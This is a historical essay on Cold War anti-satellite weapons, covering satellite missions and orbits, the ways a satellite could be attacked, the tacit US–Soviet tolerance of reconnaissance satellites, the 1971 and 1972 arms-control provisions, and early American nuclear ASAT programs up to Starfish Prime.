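# Anti-satellite weapons and restraint in space during the Cold War

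## What Cold War satellites did and how they could be attacked

An anti-satellite weapon, or ASAT, is meant to destroy, damage or disable a satellite. The United States and the Soviet Union both built such weapons during the Cold War. The first American test took place in 1959, two years after the launch of the first satellite. The Soviet Union began testing in the 1960s, and tests continued, with long pauses, into the 1980s. There is no confirmed case of either state destroying one of the other's satellites in those decades.

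Satellites were tempting targets because they flew on predictable paths, few had any defence, and both the American and Soviet governments thought their work vital. In 1960, Soviet missile crews shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Soviet territory. The satellites that took over its work crossed the same territory for decades, but the Soviet Union let them pass. This was partly because the two countries never went to war with each other, but that is probably not the whole explanation.

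### Missions and orbits

A satellite's altitude determines what it can do and which weapons can reach it. In low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 km, a satellite circles the planet in about two hours or less. It is close enough to take detailed photographs but passes over any one place only briefly. In geostationary orbit, 35,800 km above the equator, a satellite takes a day to circle the Earth, so it stays over one spot and can relay messages or keep watch continuously.

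Some reconnaissance satellites carried cameras, and others picked up radio and radar signals. The photographs let each side check whether the other was keeping arms-control agreements, and in a war they would have helped commanders find targets. Reconnaissance satellites mostly flew low, and American camera satellites sometimes flew below 200 km (Fetter, *Protecting Our Military Space Systems*, 1988).

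The Soviet Union also flew two kinds of ocean-surveillance satellite to find Western ships. One kind used radar, and the other picked up the ships' own radar and radio signals. Soviet forces could use this information to aim cruise missiles at a fleet, a danger the Reagan administration singled out in its 1984 report to Congress on anti-satellite arms control. However, *Anti-Satellite Weapons, Countermeasures, and Arms Control* (1985), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, pointed out that only one or two satellites of each kind usually operated in peacetime, so a ship was observed only occasionally.

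Communications satellites carried orders and reports between headquarters and distant forces. The Office of Technology Assessment cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of American military electronic communications went through them, though much of that traffic was administrative. The Soviet Union had most of its forces on or near its own territory, so it could fall back on landlines. Navigation satellites broadcast radio signals that ships, aircraft and vehicles used to work out their positions.

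The altitudes below describe the systems of the mid-1980s.

| Mission | Satellites | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Photography | American | Low orbit, sometimes below 200 km |
| Photography | Soviet | About 170–350 km or 360–415 km |
| Radar ocean surveillance | Soviet | About 250–265 km |
| Ocean surveillance by radio interception | Soviet | About 425–445 km |
| Other signals interception | Soviet | About 620–660 km |
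| Navigation | American Transit | About 1,000 km |
| Navigation | American NAVSTAR (the Global Positioning System) | About 20,000 km |
| Navigation | Soviet high-altitude system | About 19,000–19,200 km |
| Communications | American | Almost all geostationary |
| Communications | Soviet | Low, geostationary and highly elliptical |
| Early warning | American | Geostationary |
| Early warning | Soviet | Mostly about 600 to 39,700 km (elliptical) |

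Early-warning satellites detect missile launches by the heat of the exhaust. The United States kept three in geostationary orbit. The Soviet Union put most of its own in long, narrow elliptical orbits (Podvig 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*). Each satellite's altitude ranged from roughly 600 to 39,700 km. Its orbit was tilted about 63 degrees to the equator, and it circled the Earth every 718 minutes, or twice a day.

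The sensors on these satellites could detect a burning rocket only against black space, not against the Earth's surface. A satellite therefore had to look across the American missile fields at a grazing angle, no more than about 12 degrees above the horizon as seen from the point where the missile's engine burned out. Each satellite met that condition for about six hours a day, so at least four satellites were needed for continuous watch.

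Weak sensors were only one reason for the choice. A geostationary satellite placed to watch the United States would have been out of sight of any control station on Soviet soil. Podvig adds that early Soviet satellites wore out in about two years, and that launching such short-lived craft into geostationary orbit cost more.

The elliptical orbit brought a satellite down to 600 km, much closer to weapons on the ground than one that stayed at 35,800 km. Fetter counted this as a Soviet weakness, but the Office of Technology Assessment judged that the American weapon then in testing could not attack the Soviet warning satellites from its planned bases.

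### Ways to attack a satellite

An attacker has to find a satellite first, and this becomes much harder with distance. A radar pulse spreads out on the way to the satellite and its echo spreads out on the way back, so the energy of the echo falls with the fourth power of the range. Reflected sunlight spreads out only on the way back from the satellite, so its strength falls with the square of the range. If a satellite moves from 500 km away to 36,000 km, the reflected sunlight becomes about 5,000 times fainter and the radar echo about 27 million times fainter. Both countries therefore relied on telescopes to find high satellites, and ground-based telescopes work only at night and under clear skies.

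Of the ways to attack a satellite, a nuclear explosion requires the least accuracy. Fetter puts its damage radius at tens to thousands of kilometres, depending on the warhead's yield and the target's shielding; a conventional warhead has to come within a kilometre at most. Early American weapons used nuclear warheads because the guidance of the time could not bring an interceptor close enough for a conventional one. But a nuclear explosion could also damage the attacker's own satellites. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A History of Anti-Satellite Programs* (2012) notes that it would destroy nearby satellites in its line of sight and damage many more in low orbit over the following weeks, as radiation built up. Using a nuclear weapon would also turn a conventional war into a nuclear one.

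The Soviet Union's main weapon was a co-orbital interceptor, which enters orbit, manoeuvres close to its target and then attacks. The method is slow. The target's orbit keeps a nearly fixed orientation in space while the Earth turns underneath it, so the launch site passes beneath the orbit only twice a day. The Union of Concerned Scientists calculates that the attacker may have to wait up to twelve hours for an opportunity, and waits six on average. The chase then takes one or two revolutions, or 1.5 to 3 hours. The Soviet interceptor used its own radar for the last stretch and exploded within tens of metres of the target, throwing out shrapnel. A rocket also cannot easily enter an orbit whose tilt differs greatly from the latitude of its launch site.

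A direct-ascent interceptor climbs straight to its target without entering orbit. It can reach a satellite in low orbit in under ten minutes, according to *Space-to-Space Warfare and Proximity Operations* (Egeli, 2021), a study of threats to the satellites that support nuclear command. That leaves the defender little time to react. But the attack requires precision, because the two objects meet at very high speed and an interceptor without a nuclear warhead must strike the satellite or pass very close to it.

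An attack on geostationary satellites would lack the advantage of speed. A missile travelling at about 10 km per second takes at least an hour to reach them and needs a large booster, whose exhaust early-warning satellites would detect. Fetter observes that the defender would then have time to work out where the missile was going and alert its nuclear forces. The attacked satellites would have done at least part of their job before they were hit.

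Lasers deliver their energy at the speed of light. A weak beam temporarily dazzles a satellite's sensor, a stronger one blinds it permanently, and a very powerful one can destroy the satellite. Clouds block the beam of a ground-based laser, and a low satellite might come within range of a given laser only once in days or weeks. A high satellite stays in view for much longer, but the beam spreads out over the distance. Fetter estimated in 1988 that a good one-megawatt laser could damage an unprotected geostationary satellite by shining on it for tens of minutes. To destroy several hardened communications satellites in less than a minute, an attacker would need lasers of at least a hundred megawatts, with at least five of them around the world to cover every target.

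Jamming drowns out a receiver, either on the satellite or on the ground, with a strong signal. It causes no damage, and service returns when the transmitter stops. Spoofing, a related technique, sends false signals that the receiver accepts as real. Both require detailed knowledge of the target, such as its frequencies and the sensitivity of its receivers, and encrypted commands defeat spoofing. An attacker can easily see that a satellite has been shattered, but often cannot tell whether jamming or a laser has worked.

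An attacker could also disable satellites by using ordinary bombs or missiles against the control stations and receivers on the ground that every satellite system depends on. Fetter set this danger aside because a country can build more ground stations and make them mobile. That argument does not fit the Soviet warning satellites well, because they sent their data to a dedicated centre about 70 km southwest of Moscow. Attacking that centre would have meant a risky strike deep inside the Soviet Union.

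According to the Office of Technology Assessment, neither the Soviet interceptor nor the planned American weapon could reach a geostationary satellite as of 1985. Engineers might have modified nuclear missiles to do it, but no government would have used those lightly. The Soviet Union's apparent restraint toward American warning satellites was therefore partly a lack of suitable weapons.

### What an attack would have signalled

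Early-warning satellites could warn of a missile attack about fifteen minutes earlier than ground radars, which roughly doubled the time for a decision. They also independently confirmed radar warnings. Neither service was useful in a conventional war, so an opponent that destroyed the satellites would have gained little unless it planned to launch nuclear missiles next. The government that owned them would therefore have had trouble finding an innocent explanation for the attack.

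According to the Office of Technology Assessment, warning data from these satellites matter most during a non-nuclear war, when leaders most fear a nuclear strike and most need reassurance that none is under way. A government that loses the satellites loses that reassurance. If it also plans to launch its own missiles before the enemy's arrive, a policy known as launch on warning, it has only minutes to decide without their data whether it is under attack.

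This reasoning applies less strongly to the Soviet Union. Podvig argues that the country never had a system able to detect every kind of launch, and that early warning played a limited part in its nuclear operations. Soviet commanders had also seen satellites fail on their own. The early models carried an explosive package that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 destroyed themselves this way before engineers removed the packages in 1983. Commanders would not have taken the failure of one satellite as a sign of war, but several failing together during a crisis would have been much harder to dismiss.

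Destroying a Soviet ocean-surveillance satellite would have sent a different message from destroying an early-warning satellite, because it would have made American ships harder to find without affecting Soviet warning of a nuclear attack. Navigation satellites were mostly similar to ocean-surveillance satellites in this respect. Losing them would have made bombers and submarines less accurate against heavily protected targets, but Fetter points out that neither side needed such accuracy to destroy most military bases, industries or cities.

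A single satellite could serve both nuclear and conventional purposes. NAVSTAR satellites carried sensors that detected nuclear explosions, which leaders could use to confirm an attack before they retaliated. Communications satellites could carry orders to both an infantry division and a nuclear submarine. Camera satellites fell somewhere between the purely nuclear and the purely conventional. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, told the Senate in 1984 that if the Soviet Union attacked the satellites the United States relied on to follow a conventional war, Washington would have to deter further attacks on "our eyes and ears". The victim of a limited attack could therefore mistake it for a larger one.

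### Tacit restraint

Rivals who want to keep some targets off limits can sign a treaty, and from the early 1970s agreements gave certain satellites partial protection. Rivals can also reach an understanding without writing anything down. The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known account of how this works. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) distinguished explicit bargaining, in which the parties exchange offers, from tacit bargaining, in which adversaries watch each other's actions and consider how their own will be interpreted. *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (Schelling, 1957) took up the same problem for states at war.

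Actions are more convincing than promises in such bargaining because they are harder to fake. Schelling writes in *The Strategy of Conflict* that moves have "an evidential quality that mere speech has not", though he grants that they can be ambiguous or even deliberately deceptive. When a country stops testing a weapon, its rival can observe the change but still has to decide whether the reason is goodwill, a technical failure or a shortage of money.

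Schelling's standard example is poison gas, which the main powers of the Second World War held in reserve and did not use against each other in battle. The blog Isegoria reproduces the passage in *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*. The European powers had signed a protocol against chemical weapons in 1925, but Schelling denies that the signatures explain their restraint. The understanding held because each side chose to keep it and could answer gas with gas. The simplicity of "no gas" also helped, because allowing "some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom.

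Tacit restraint means holding back because the other side does too, without a written agreement. "No attacks on satellites" is a simple limit, like "no gas". A rule that spared warning satellites but allowed attacks on ocean-surveillance satellites would have been closer to "some gas", because many satellites did more than one job. The comparison is weaker in another respect. Gas stayed in storage through years of total war between countries that had it ready, but the superpowers' restraint in space was never tested by such a war. Their peacetime record is therefore weaker evidence of what either would have done in one.

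A state can show restraint by declining to build a weapon, by building it but not testing it, or by testing it but never using it against an enemy. The Soviet Union stopped testing its interceptor in 1983 but kept it in service for another decade, so it showed restraint in testing and use but not in possession.

Rivals can detect the use or testing of anti-satellite weapons much more easily than their possession. The owner of a satellite will usually notice if someone destroys it, and tracking stations can detect tests in orbit. But the American weapon of the 1980s was small enough to hide, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned that Soviet leaders might suspect the United States of secretly keeping some even after a ban.

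Stopping tests gives countries somewhat less reason to keep anti-satellite weapons, since commanders are less likely to trust a weapon that nobody has fired. This works best for interceptors that must home in on a target in space. It does little about the long-range nuclear missiles that both countries kept for other purposes, or the nuclear-armed interceptors that the Soviet Union used to defend Moscow against missiles, both of which could have destroyed satellites in low orbit. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore concluded that no agreement could remove the ability to attack satellites, and it advised the United States to make its satellites and ground stations harder to disable whatever the negotiators achieved.

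## How spy satellites came to be tolerated, 1955–1972

In the 1950s the Soviet government treated photography of its territory from above as espionage, and aviation law supported that view. The Chicago Convention of 1944 gave every state sovereignty over the air above its land. No treaty settled how high that sovereignty extended, because nothing yet flew above the atmosphere. Yet in 1972 the Soviet Union promised in writing not to interfere with the instruments, chiefly satellites, that the United States used to count Soviet missiles.

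### Open Skies, Sputnik and the U-2

In July 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their military sites, a plan called Open Skies. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected it as an "espionage plot". Sislin and Caddell (2017), in *From U-2 to CORONA*, read his refusal partly as loyalty to the rule that each state controls its own airspace and partly as an effort to hide Soviet military weakness. Eisenhower then authorised flights by the U-2, a plane built to fly above the reach of Soviet defences. Soviet radars tracked it from the first flights, and Moscow protested, but Soviet forces could not shoot one down for almost four years.

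Satellites offered another way to take the pictures. In 1946, according to *Origins of U.S. Space Policy*, engineers at the research group RAND had ruled out satellites as weapons carriers but recommended them for reconnaissance. The Eisenhower administration planned to present its first satellite as a contribution to the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, which involved scientists from more than 60 countries.

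The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on 4 October 1957. It crossed other countries without their permission, and no government objected. Four days later Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told Eisenhower that Sputnik had established "the international characteristic of orbital space". Those at the meeting agreed that the United States would learn more from free use of orbit than the Soviet Union would. One Soviet scholar tried to preserve the old rule against flying over a country without permission by arguing that Sputnik had not flown over anyone, since the countries had turned underneath it.

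Sputnik was a precedent for overflight but not for spying, because it carried no camera. A government could accept foreign satellites overhead and still object to those that spied, and Soviet writers soon took that position. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry 1977), a RAND analyst's paper on arms control, cites a 1960 article in a Moscow journal that called collecting intelligence by satellite "unlawful".

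Khrushchev was more relaxed about satellites in private. After Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, he demanded an apology from Eisenhower at a summit in Paris. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, told him he was making too much of the flight, since Soviet satellites passed over France every day without permission. Khrushchev replied that he cared only about what flew over the Soviet Union "with a man in it". Eisenhower wrote "most interesting" in his notes. According to a later State Department memo, Khrushchev also offered at the summit to let the United States take as many satellite pictures as it wanted.

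In August 1960 an American aircraft caught in mid-air the first film capsule from CORONA, the first successful reconnaissance satellite. On 20 August *The New York Times* reported the capsule's recovery and the sentencing of the captured U-2 pilot on the same front page, without connecting the two. The Soviet government did not protest about the satellite.

### The claim that disappeared in 1963

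In December 1961 the United Nations General Assembly resolved that international law applied in outer space, that every nation could explore and use it, and that none could claim it as territory. The resolution did not settle whether states could spy from space. In May 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered a review of that question in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156* (1962). A document from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency that ran the American satellites, lists the policy's aims, including freedom to operate without anyone's consent, the prevention of foreign "political or physical interference", and secrecy about the details. These aims were hard to reconcile because American diplomats had to win acceptance for satellites whose existence they would not admit. Documents collected by Richelson in *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976*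 show that when some officials suggested disclosure, others replied that the Soviet Union would probably react badly.

Soviet diplomats were meanwhile seeking a ban on spy satellites. Sislin and Caddell report that in September 1963 the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations amended a draft declaration on space law to prohibit using satellites to gather intelligence. The declaration that the General Assembly adopted that December contained no such prohibition, but the Soviet Union accepted it. Buono's *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of space in American foreign policy, describes the declaration's rules on liability for damage, jurisdiction over spacecraft and help for astronauts in distress.

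The Soviet Union stopped pressing for a ban on reconnaissance satellites without announcing a change of mind, so historians have to infer one from what the declaration left out. In January 1964 the American diplomat U. Alexis Johnson described the Soviet attitude as a mixture of muted complaint and reluctant acceptance. Later that year Thomas Hughes, head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, noted that the Soviets had still not publicly conceded that satellite reconnaissance was legitimate. He suspected they were saving the concession to trade for something.

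The usual explanation for why the Soviet Union came to tolerate spy satellites is that it now had its own. In July 1962 Khrushchev told the American ambassador that he had seen Soviet satellite photographs of airfields, and even of planes on them. A ban on spy satellites would have outlawed the programme that took these photographs. Brookings's *Neither Star Wars nor Sanctuary* suggests that such satellites may have been useful to Moscow for watching Cuba, China and Europe as well as the United States.

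The dates fit this explanation only loosely. Khrushchev spoke tolerantly of satellites in May 1960, before the Soviet Union had any that took photographs. His diplomats were still asking for a ban 14 months after he described the Soviet pictures. The new satellites gave Moscow a reason to drop the claim, but they do not explain why it did so in late 1963.

Khrushchev's own remarks point to other motives. He told the ambassador that photographs did not show what a plane was for or what a factory made, and that a country could always conceal the essentials. He also preferred satellites to inspectors and spy planes. In July 1963, by Perry's account, he suggested to the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, that satellites could replace inspectors on Soviet soil in checking a nuclear test ban. In May 1964 he warned the American columnist Drew Pearson that the two countries would clash if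 American planes kept flying over Cuba, and said satellites could supply the same information.

Soviet forces also had little choice in the early years. Sislin and Caddell note that at first the Soviets could not even track the American satellites, let alone shoot them down. A protest would have drawn attention to that weakness.

The evidence for all of these motives is thin. It is mostly American records of private conversations between Khrushchev and people he may have wanted to impress or reassure. Sislin and Caddell conclude that both governments expected to gain more from free access to space than they would lose. This fits how the governments behaved, but Sislin and Caddell inferred it from that behaviour and do not draw on any record of Soviet leaders discussing the choice among themselves.

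### What the Outer Space Treaty left open

A General Assembly declaration does not bind states as a treaty does. In May 1966, as the first crewed Moon landings approached, President Lyndon Johnson proposed turning the principles of 1961 and 1963 into a treaty. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of space. American negotiators accepted the wider scope because, Buono writes, it did not interfere with any of their plans. Negotiators argued hardest about visits to bases on the Moon and access to tracking stations on Earth. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Outer Space Treaty on 27 January 1967.

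Article II of the treaty forbids states to claim any part of space as territory. Article IV forbids them to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit or on celestial bodies. It also bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but does not ban them in the empty space around the Earth. Under Article VII, a state that launches an object is liable for damage the object does to others. Under Article IX, a state should consult before doing anything that might cause "potentially harmful interference" with other countries' peaceful activities in space.

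The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 left most anti-satellite weapons legal. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Article IV does not cover direct-ascent interceptors, even those with nuclear warheads. The United States had such missiles on a Pacific island when it signed the treaty. The article also does not cover co-orbital interceptors with ordinary explosives, which the Soviet Union began testing in 1968. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear explosions in space, so both countries could build and deploy nuclear interceptors but could not legally test them by detonating them there.

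The ban on orbiting nuclear weapons did not cover missiles designed to carry a warhead through only part of an orbit. The Soviet military tested one two days before the Soviet ambassador signed the treaty. The superpowers did not ban such missiles by name until the second strategic arms treaty, SALT II, in 1979.

The Outer Space Treaty's protection for a satellite in orbit is vague. Article III applies the United Nations Charter to space. The Charter forbids the use of force but preserves the right of self-defence, which a government could invoke to justify attacking a satellite. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that satellites had some legal protection, but that its precise nature was unclear.

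No article of the treaty mentions reconnaissance. *Antisatellite Warfare without Nuclear Risk* reports that the superpowers interpreted the treaty as protecting satellites used for early warning, crisis communication and verification, but not those used for aggression. This was an understanding between governments, and the text does not distinguish a satellite that watches for missile launches from one that helps a cruise missile find a ship.

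Savranskaya (2025) writes in *Review Essay 124*, a review of the historian Aaron Bateman's book *Weapons in Space*, that the silence on anti-satellite weapons was deliberate. Both countries were researching such weapons and did not want a treaty to limit that research.

### The duty to report interference

The first written rule about attacks on warning systems came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in November 1969. One group of negotiators worked on the danger of accidental war, which led to the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in Washington on 30 September 1971. It took effect that day and has no end date.

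Article 3 obliges each country to notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or if there are "signs of interference with these systems or with related communications facilities". In either case, the duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, Article 5 requires each side to reduce the chance that the other will misinterpret its actions. Article 6 makes the hot line between Washington and Moscow the main channel for urgent messages.

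If an American warning satellite stopped transmitting during a crisis, officials in Washington would not know whether it had broken down or whether a Soviet attack had begun. Under Article 3 they would have to report any signs of interference, and the Soviet government could then deny responsibility or explain itself. A denial might be false, but the exchange would give both governments something to do before they assumed the worst.

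Article 3 does not forbid interference, so a country could disable a warning satellite without violating it, as long as it gave the required notice. The article also does not mention satellites. It refers to "missile warning systems", which include radars on the ground.

### National technical means

The main agreement to come out of SALT needed a way to detect cheating. Perry writes that from 1946 to 1970 the United States insisted on some form of ground inspection, which the Soviet Union usually rejected as an excuse for espionage. Satellites offered a way to check compliance without inspectors on the ground. By 1968 American analysts trusted satellite photographs enough to state flatly that the Soviet Union had started no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year.

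Using spy satellites to verify arms control agreements risked exposing them. According to Dwayne Day's *Arms control and satellites* (2022), which draws on declassified National Reconnaissance Office files, NASA head Thomas Paine proposed a separate, openly acknowledged satellite just for verification in May 1969, so that the secret ones could stay secret. The government rejected the idea. Negotiators relied on the phrase "national technical means of verification", which covered satellites, aircraft and listening stations without naming any of them. The United States did not publicly admit that it flew reconnaissance satellites until 1978.

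American officials wanted the Soviet Union to promise not to interfere with their spy satellites. In October 1970 the Soviet Union tested its satellite interceptor. The next month, a rocket fault left the first satellite of a new American missile-warning series in the wrong orbit. The French press then reported that someone had interfered with an American satellite. The NRO had no sign of interference with its own satellites, but the reports worried NATO governments, which feared that the planned arms control agreement would lack a clause against interference.

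The Soviet negotiators also wanted protection for their satellites. An American account of the talks in late 1970 records their "desire to protect their own satellite capability" and an implied understanding that neither side would interfere. This is better evidence of Soviet motives than Khrushchev's informal remarks because it concerns what the delegation sought in a negotiation, though it too comes from an American file.

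The two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. It limited defences against long-range missiles, and Article XII set out how each side would check on the other:

- Each country uses its national technical means to verify compliance, "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law".
- Each promises to leave the other's national technical means alone when they operate in that manner.
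- Each undertakes not to use deliberate concealment that impedes verification. Existing practices in construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul may continue.

The SALT I Interim Agreement, signed at the same time as the ABM Treaty, capped the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Perry notes that its Article V is identical to the treaty's Article XII, except that it refers to "this Interim Agreement" instead of "this Treaty". Article XIII of the treaty also assigned a joint commission to consider unintended interference, so a government that suspected an accident could raise it there.

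The condition about international law was a possible loophole, because neither article settled whether satellite reconnaissance was legal. The American delegation planned to read a statement into the record that the duty would require no change in current practices, and expected the Soviet side to stay silent. But on 2 February 1972 the Soviet delegation said it would respond that Article XII was adequate and needed no such statement. After that, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an agreed statement that current practices were legal, while the State Department, the CIA and the arms-control agency wanted no formal statement. An NRO officer warned that without a statement the Soviets might later challenge the satellites, or American listening stations in other countries.

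Soviet negotiators said in 1970 that they distinguished permissible "national means" from "espionage", and gave the U-2 as an example of espionage. Perry writes that nobody established whether they objected to the plane's flights through Soviet airspace or to the detail in its photographs. If they objected to the detail, the problem was already serious, because GAMBIT, an American satellite first launched in 1963, took pictures roughly as good as the U-2's, according to Day. The American delegation did not press the question, and Perry saw a risk that Moscow might one day reclassify some satellites as espionage devices and claim the right to interfere with them.

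### Which satellites had protection

The articles of 1972 protected satellites according to what they did. The table combines them with the 1971 duty to report interference.

| Satellite | Duty to report interference (1971) | Ban on interference (1972) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographic reconnaissance | No | Yes, when used for verification |
| Signals interception | No | Probably, when used for verification |
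| Early warning | Yes | Doubtful |
| Communications | Only for links that serve warning systems | No clear protection |
| Navigation | No | No |
| Ocean surveillance | No | No |

Photographic satellites had the strongest claim to protection, because both governments understood "national technical means" to include them. Satellites that intercepted signals could also help with verification. Some picked up the data Soviet missiles transmitted during test flights, and others could detect the new radars a missile-defence system would need. But the text listed no types of satellite, so a government could dispute whether a particular one qualified.

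Article XII might not have prohibited an attack on an early-warning satellite. These satellites watched for launches and did little to check the number of missiles or defences; Day describes the American ones as having very limited use for treaty monitoring. Although they were among the most important satellites for avoiding nuclear war, the other agreement gave them weaker protection. It required interference to be reported but did not prohibit it.

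Article XII of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned interference with satellites used to verify compliance, but it did not cover satellites that supported combat. The same photographic satellite could count missile silos on one pass and find targets for bombers on the next, and the article did not specify how to treat a satellite used for both purposes. It also covered only American and Soviet systems, so it would not have protected a British or French satellite.

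The articles also did not define interference, though destroying a covered satellite or blinding its camera plainly counted. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the SALT agreements left states free to develop, test and deploy weapons able to attack national technical means. The ABM Treaty did restrict anti-satellite weapons that could also shoot down long-range missiles, banning them at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

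The ban on interference made no exception for war, but few people expected it to survive one. The Office of Technology Assessment described it as protection against peacetime attack. In *Space Assurance or Space Dominance*, Krepon and Clary (2003) write that both superpowers clearly understood that a strategic conflict would extend into space. Later arms-control treaties repeated the ban, but it lapsed when they did.

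### Gaddis's "reconnaissance satellite regime"

The American historian John Lewis Gaddis gave this history its best-known interpretation in *The Long Peace* (1987), a book about why the Cold War never became a direct war between the superpowers. He called the arrangement a "reconnaissance satellite regime", using the international relations term for a set of shared expectations, written or unwritten, about how states will behave. In Gaddis's account, the two governments came to tolerate each other's satellites without negotiating, and the agreements of 1972 put an existing practice into words. The practice made relations steadier because a government that could see its rival's missiles had less reason to fear a surprise attack.

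The order of events supports him. The Soviet Union stopped seeking a ban on spy satellites more than eight years before it signed Article XII, and American satellites photographed its territory throughout that time. This is close to what Schelling meant by tacit bargaining, and it meant neither government had to admit publicly what the satellites were for.

Gaddis wrote while most of the records were still secret. Bateman has since used many declassified American documents, and his book gives more weight to anti-satellite weapons. In Savranskaya's summary of the book, these weapons were a central issue from the first American test in 1959, both between American and Soviet negotiators and within successive American administrations. An article in War on the Rocks describes the same division in Washington, where some officials wanted to keep space safe for reconnaissance and others wanted to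 be able to shoot down Soviet satellites.

Bateman's evidence is compatible with the core of Gaddis's account, but it suggests that the regime was narrower: each side tolerated the other's spy satellites in peacetime while preparing to attack them in a war. The United States kept nuclear-armed interceptors ready during the 1960s, and the Soviet Union tested its own interceptor while its diplomats were negotiating the clause against interference.

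The evidence for the Soviet side is still weaker. The Soviet papers that Savranskaya mentions in Bateman's book come from an official who worked on arms control late in the Soviet period, and Bateman uses them to discuss the reaction to Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme of the 1980s. They are not evidence of why Moscow let its claim drop in 1963.

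## American nuclear-armed anti-satellite missiles, 1959–1975

In 1963, the year the Soviet Union stopped pressing for a ban on spy satellites, the United States put its first anti-satellite missile on alert. American officials justified it mainly by citing the danger of Soviet bombs in orbit. The missile and its successor both carried nuclear warheads, which would have damaged American satellites as well.

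### Bold Orion and SAINT

On 13 October 1959, in a test for the Bold Orion programme, a B-47 bomber launched an experimental ballistic missile at Explorer VI, an American scientific satellite. According to *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons*, a case study from the 1980s, the missile passed within about four miles (6 km) of the satellite. Only a nuclear warhead could have destroyed the satellite from that distance. Grier writes in *Project Spike The Flying Tomato* that the result was within expectations, but that the Air Force eventually lost interest.

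President Eisenhower was wary of such weapons. *The United States and Soviet ASAT Programs* quotes Herbert York, his head of Pentagon research, recalling that the president limited one anti-satellite programme to studies and forbade publicity about it because he did not want anyone interfering with American satellites. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, argued that satellites mattered more to the United States than to the Soviet Union, which could learn most of what it wanted from the American press.

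The Air Force meanwhile worked on a satellite called SAINT to inspect other satellites in orbit. The Pentagon approved the project in late 1960, at a projected cost of $56 million for four inspector satellites and four targets. SAINT was to come within 50 feet (15 metres) of a satellite and examine it with several sensors, including radiation detectors. Planners expected later versions to carry a weapon. *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons* notes that inspection was politically safer to propose than destruction and often served as a substitute for it.

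By December 1962 SAINT had cost more than $100 million, and the Air Force cancelled its test flights. NORAD, the air-defence command that would have operated it, had objected that the Soviet Union could exhaust the system by launching cheap decoys and that SAINT could not disable a satellite it found to be hostile. NASA's Gemini spacecraft were about to demonstrate the basic techniques of meeting another craft in orbit anyway.

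### The fear of bombs in orbit

Soviet leaders encouraged the fear that they would put bombs in orbit. Khrushchev boasted that his country could do it. In February 1963 the Kennedy administration published a statement by Marshal Biriuzov, chief of the Soviet rocket forces, that missiles could now be launched from satellites on command. A month earlier, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had told Congress that the Soviet Union might already be able to put bombs in orbit, or might soon be able to.

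American analysts were less worried. The CIA doubted that the Soviet Union would have an effective orbital weapon before the late 1960s. Pentagon officials who had studied the idea for American use thought it inferior to an ordinary long-range missile, because a bomb in orbit would be more expensive, less accurate and harder to control. *Shooting Down a "Star"* (Chun, 2000), a history of the Air Force's weapon, suggests that these studies added to the fear, because officers presumed that if the United States could build a bombing satellite, the Soviet Union could too. Despite the analysts' doubts, President Kennedy ordered an anti-satellite weapon at the "earliest practicable time".

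McNamara also wanted the weapons so that the United States could respond in kind if anyone interfered with its satellites, according to John McLucas, a later secretary of the Air Force. President Johnson gave a different reason when he revealed the weapons in September 1964, during an election campaign in which his opponent called him soft on defence. He said their purpose was to destroy "bomb-carrying satellites", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

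The threat of Soviet bombs in orbit began to recede in October 1963, when both governments endorsed a United Nations resolution against putting nuclear weapons there. Kennedy kept the anti-satellite programme going because the resolution provided no means of inspection. The Outer Space Treaty made the ban binding in 1967. Soviet tests of missiles that flew through part of an orbit revived the fear later in the decade, but the Soviet Union never stationed bombs in space.

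### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962 the United States launched a Thor missile from Johnston Island, in the Pacific, and exploded its 1.4-megaton warhead about 400 km up. The test, Starfish Prime, was meant to show what large nuclear explosions do at high altitude. It disrupted electrical systems in Hawaii, more than 1,000 km away, and surrounded the Earth with a belt of radiation.

Three small American tests in 1958 had already produced artificial radiation belts, but Starfish Prime's was far stronger than expected. Scientific American quotes Brown, a scientist who worked on the communications satellite Telstar 1, as saying the electron flow was a hundred times the predicted level.

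In *The Man-Made Radiation Belts*, the NASA physicist Wilmot Hess explains how the belt formed. When a uranium nucleus splits, its unstable fragments give off fast electrons. The Earth's magnetic field makes each electron spiral around a field line. Near the ends of the line the field grows stronger and turns the electron back, so it bounces between the northern and southern hemispheres about once a second. The field is slightly weaker on the outer side of each turn of the spiral, which makes the electron drift eastward around the Earth in about an hour. Within hours the electrons from a single explosion form a shell around the planet. A radio observatory in Peru picked up noise from the drifting electrons six minutes after the test.

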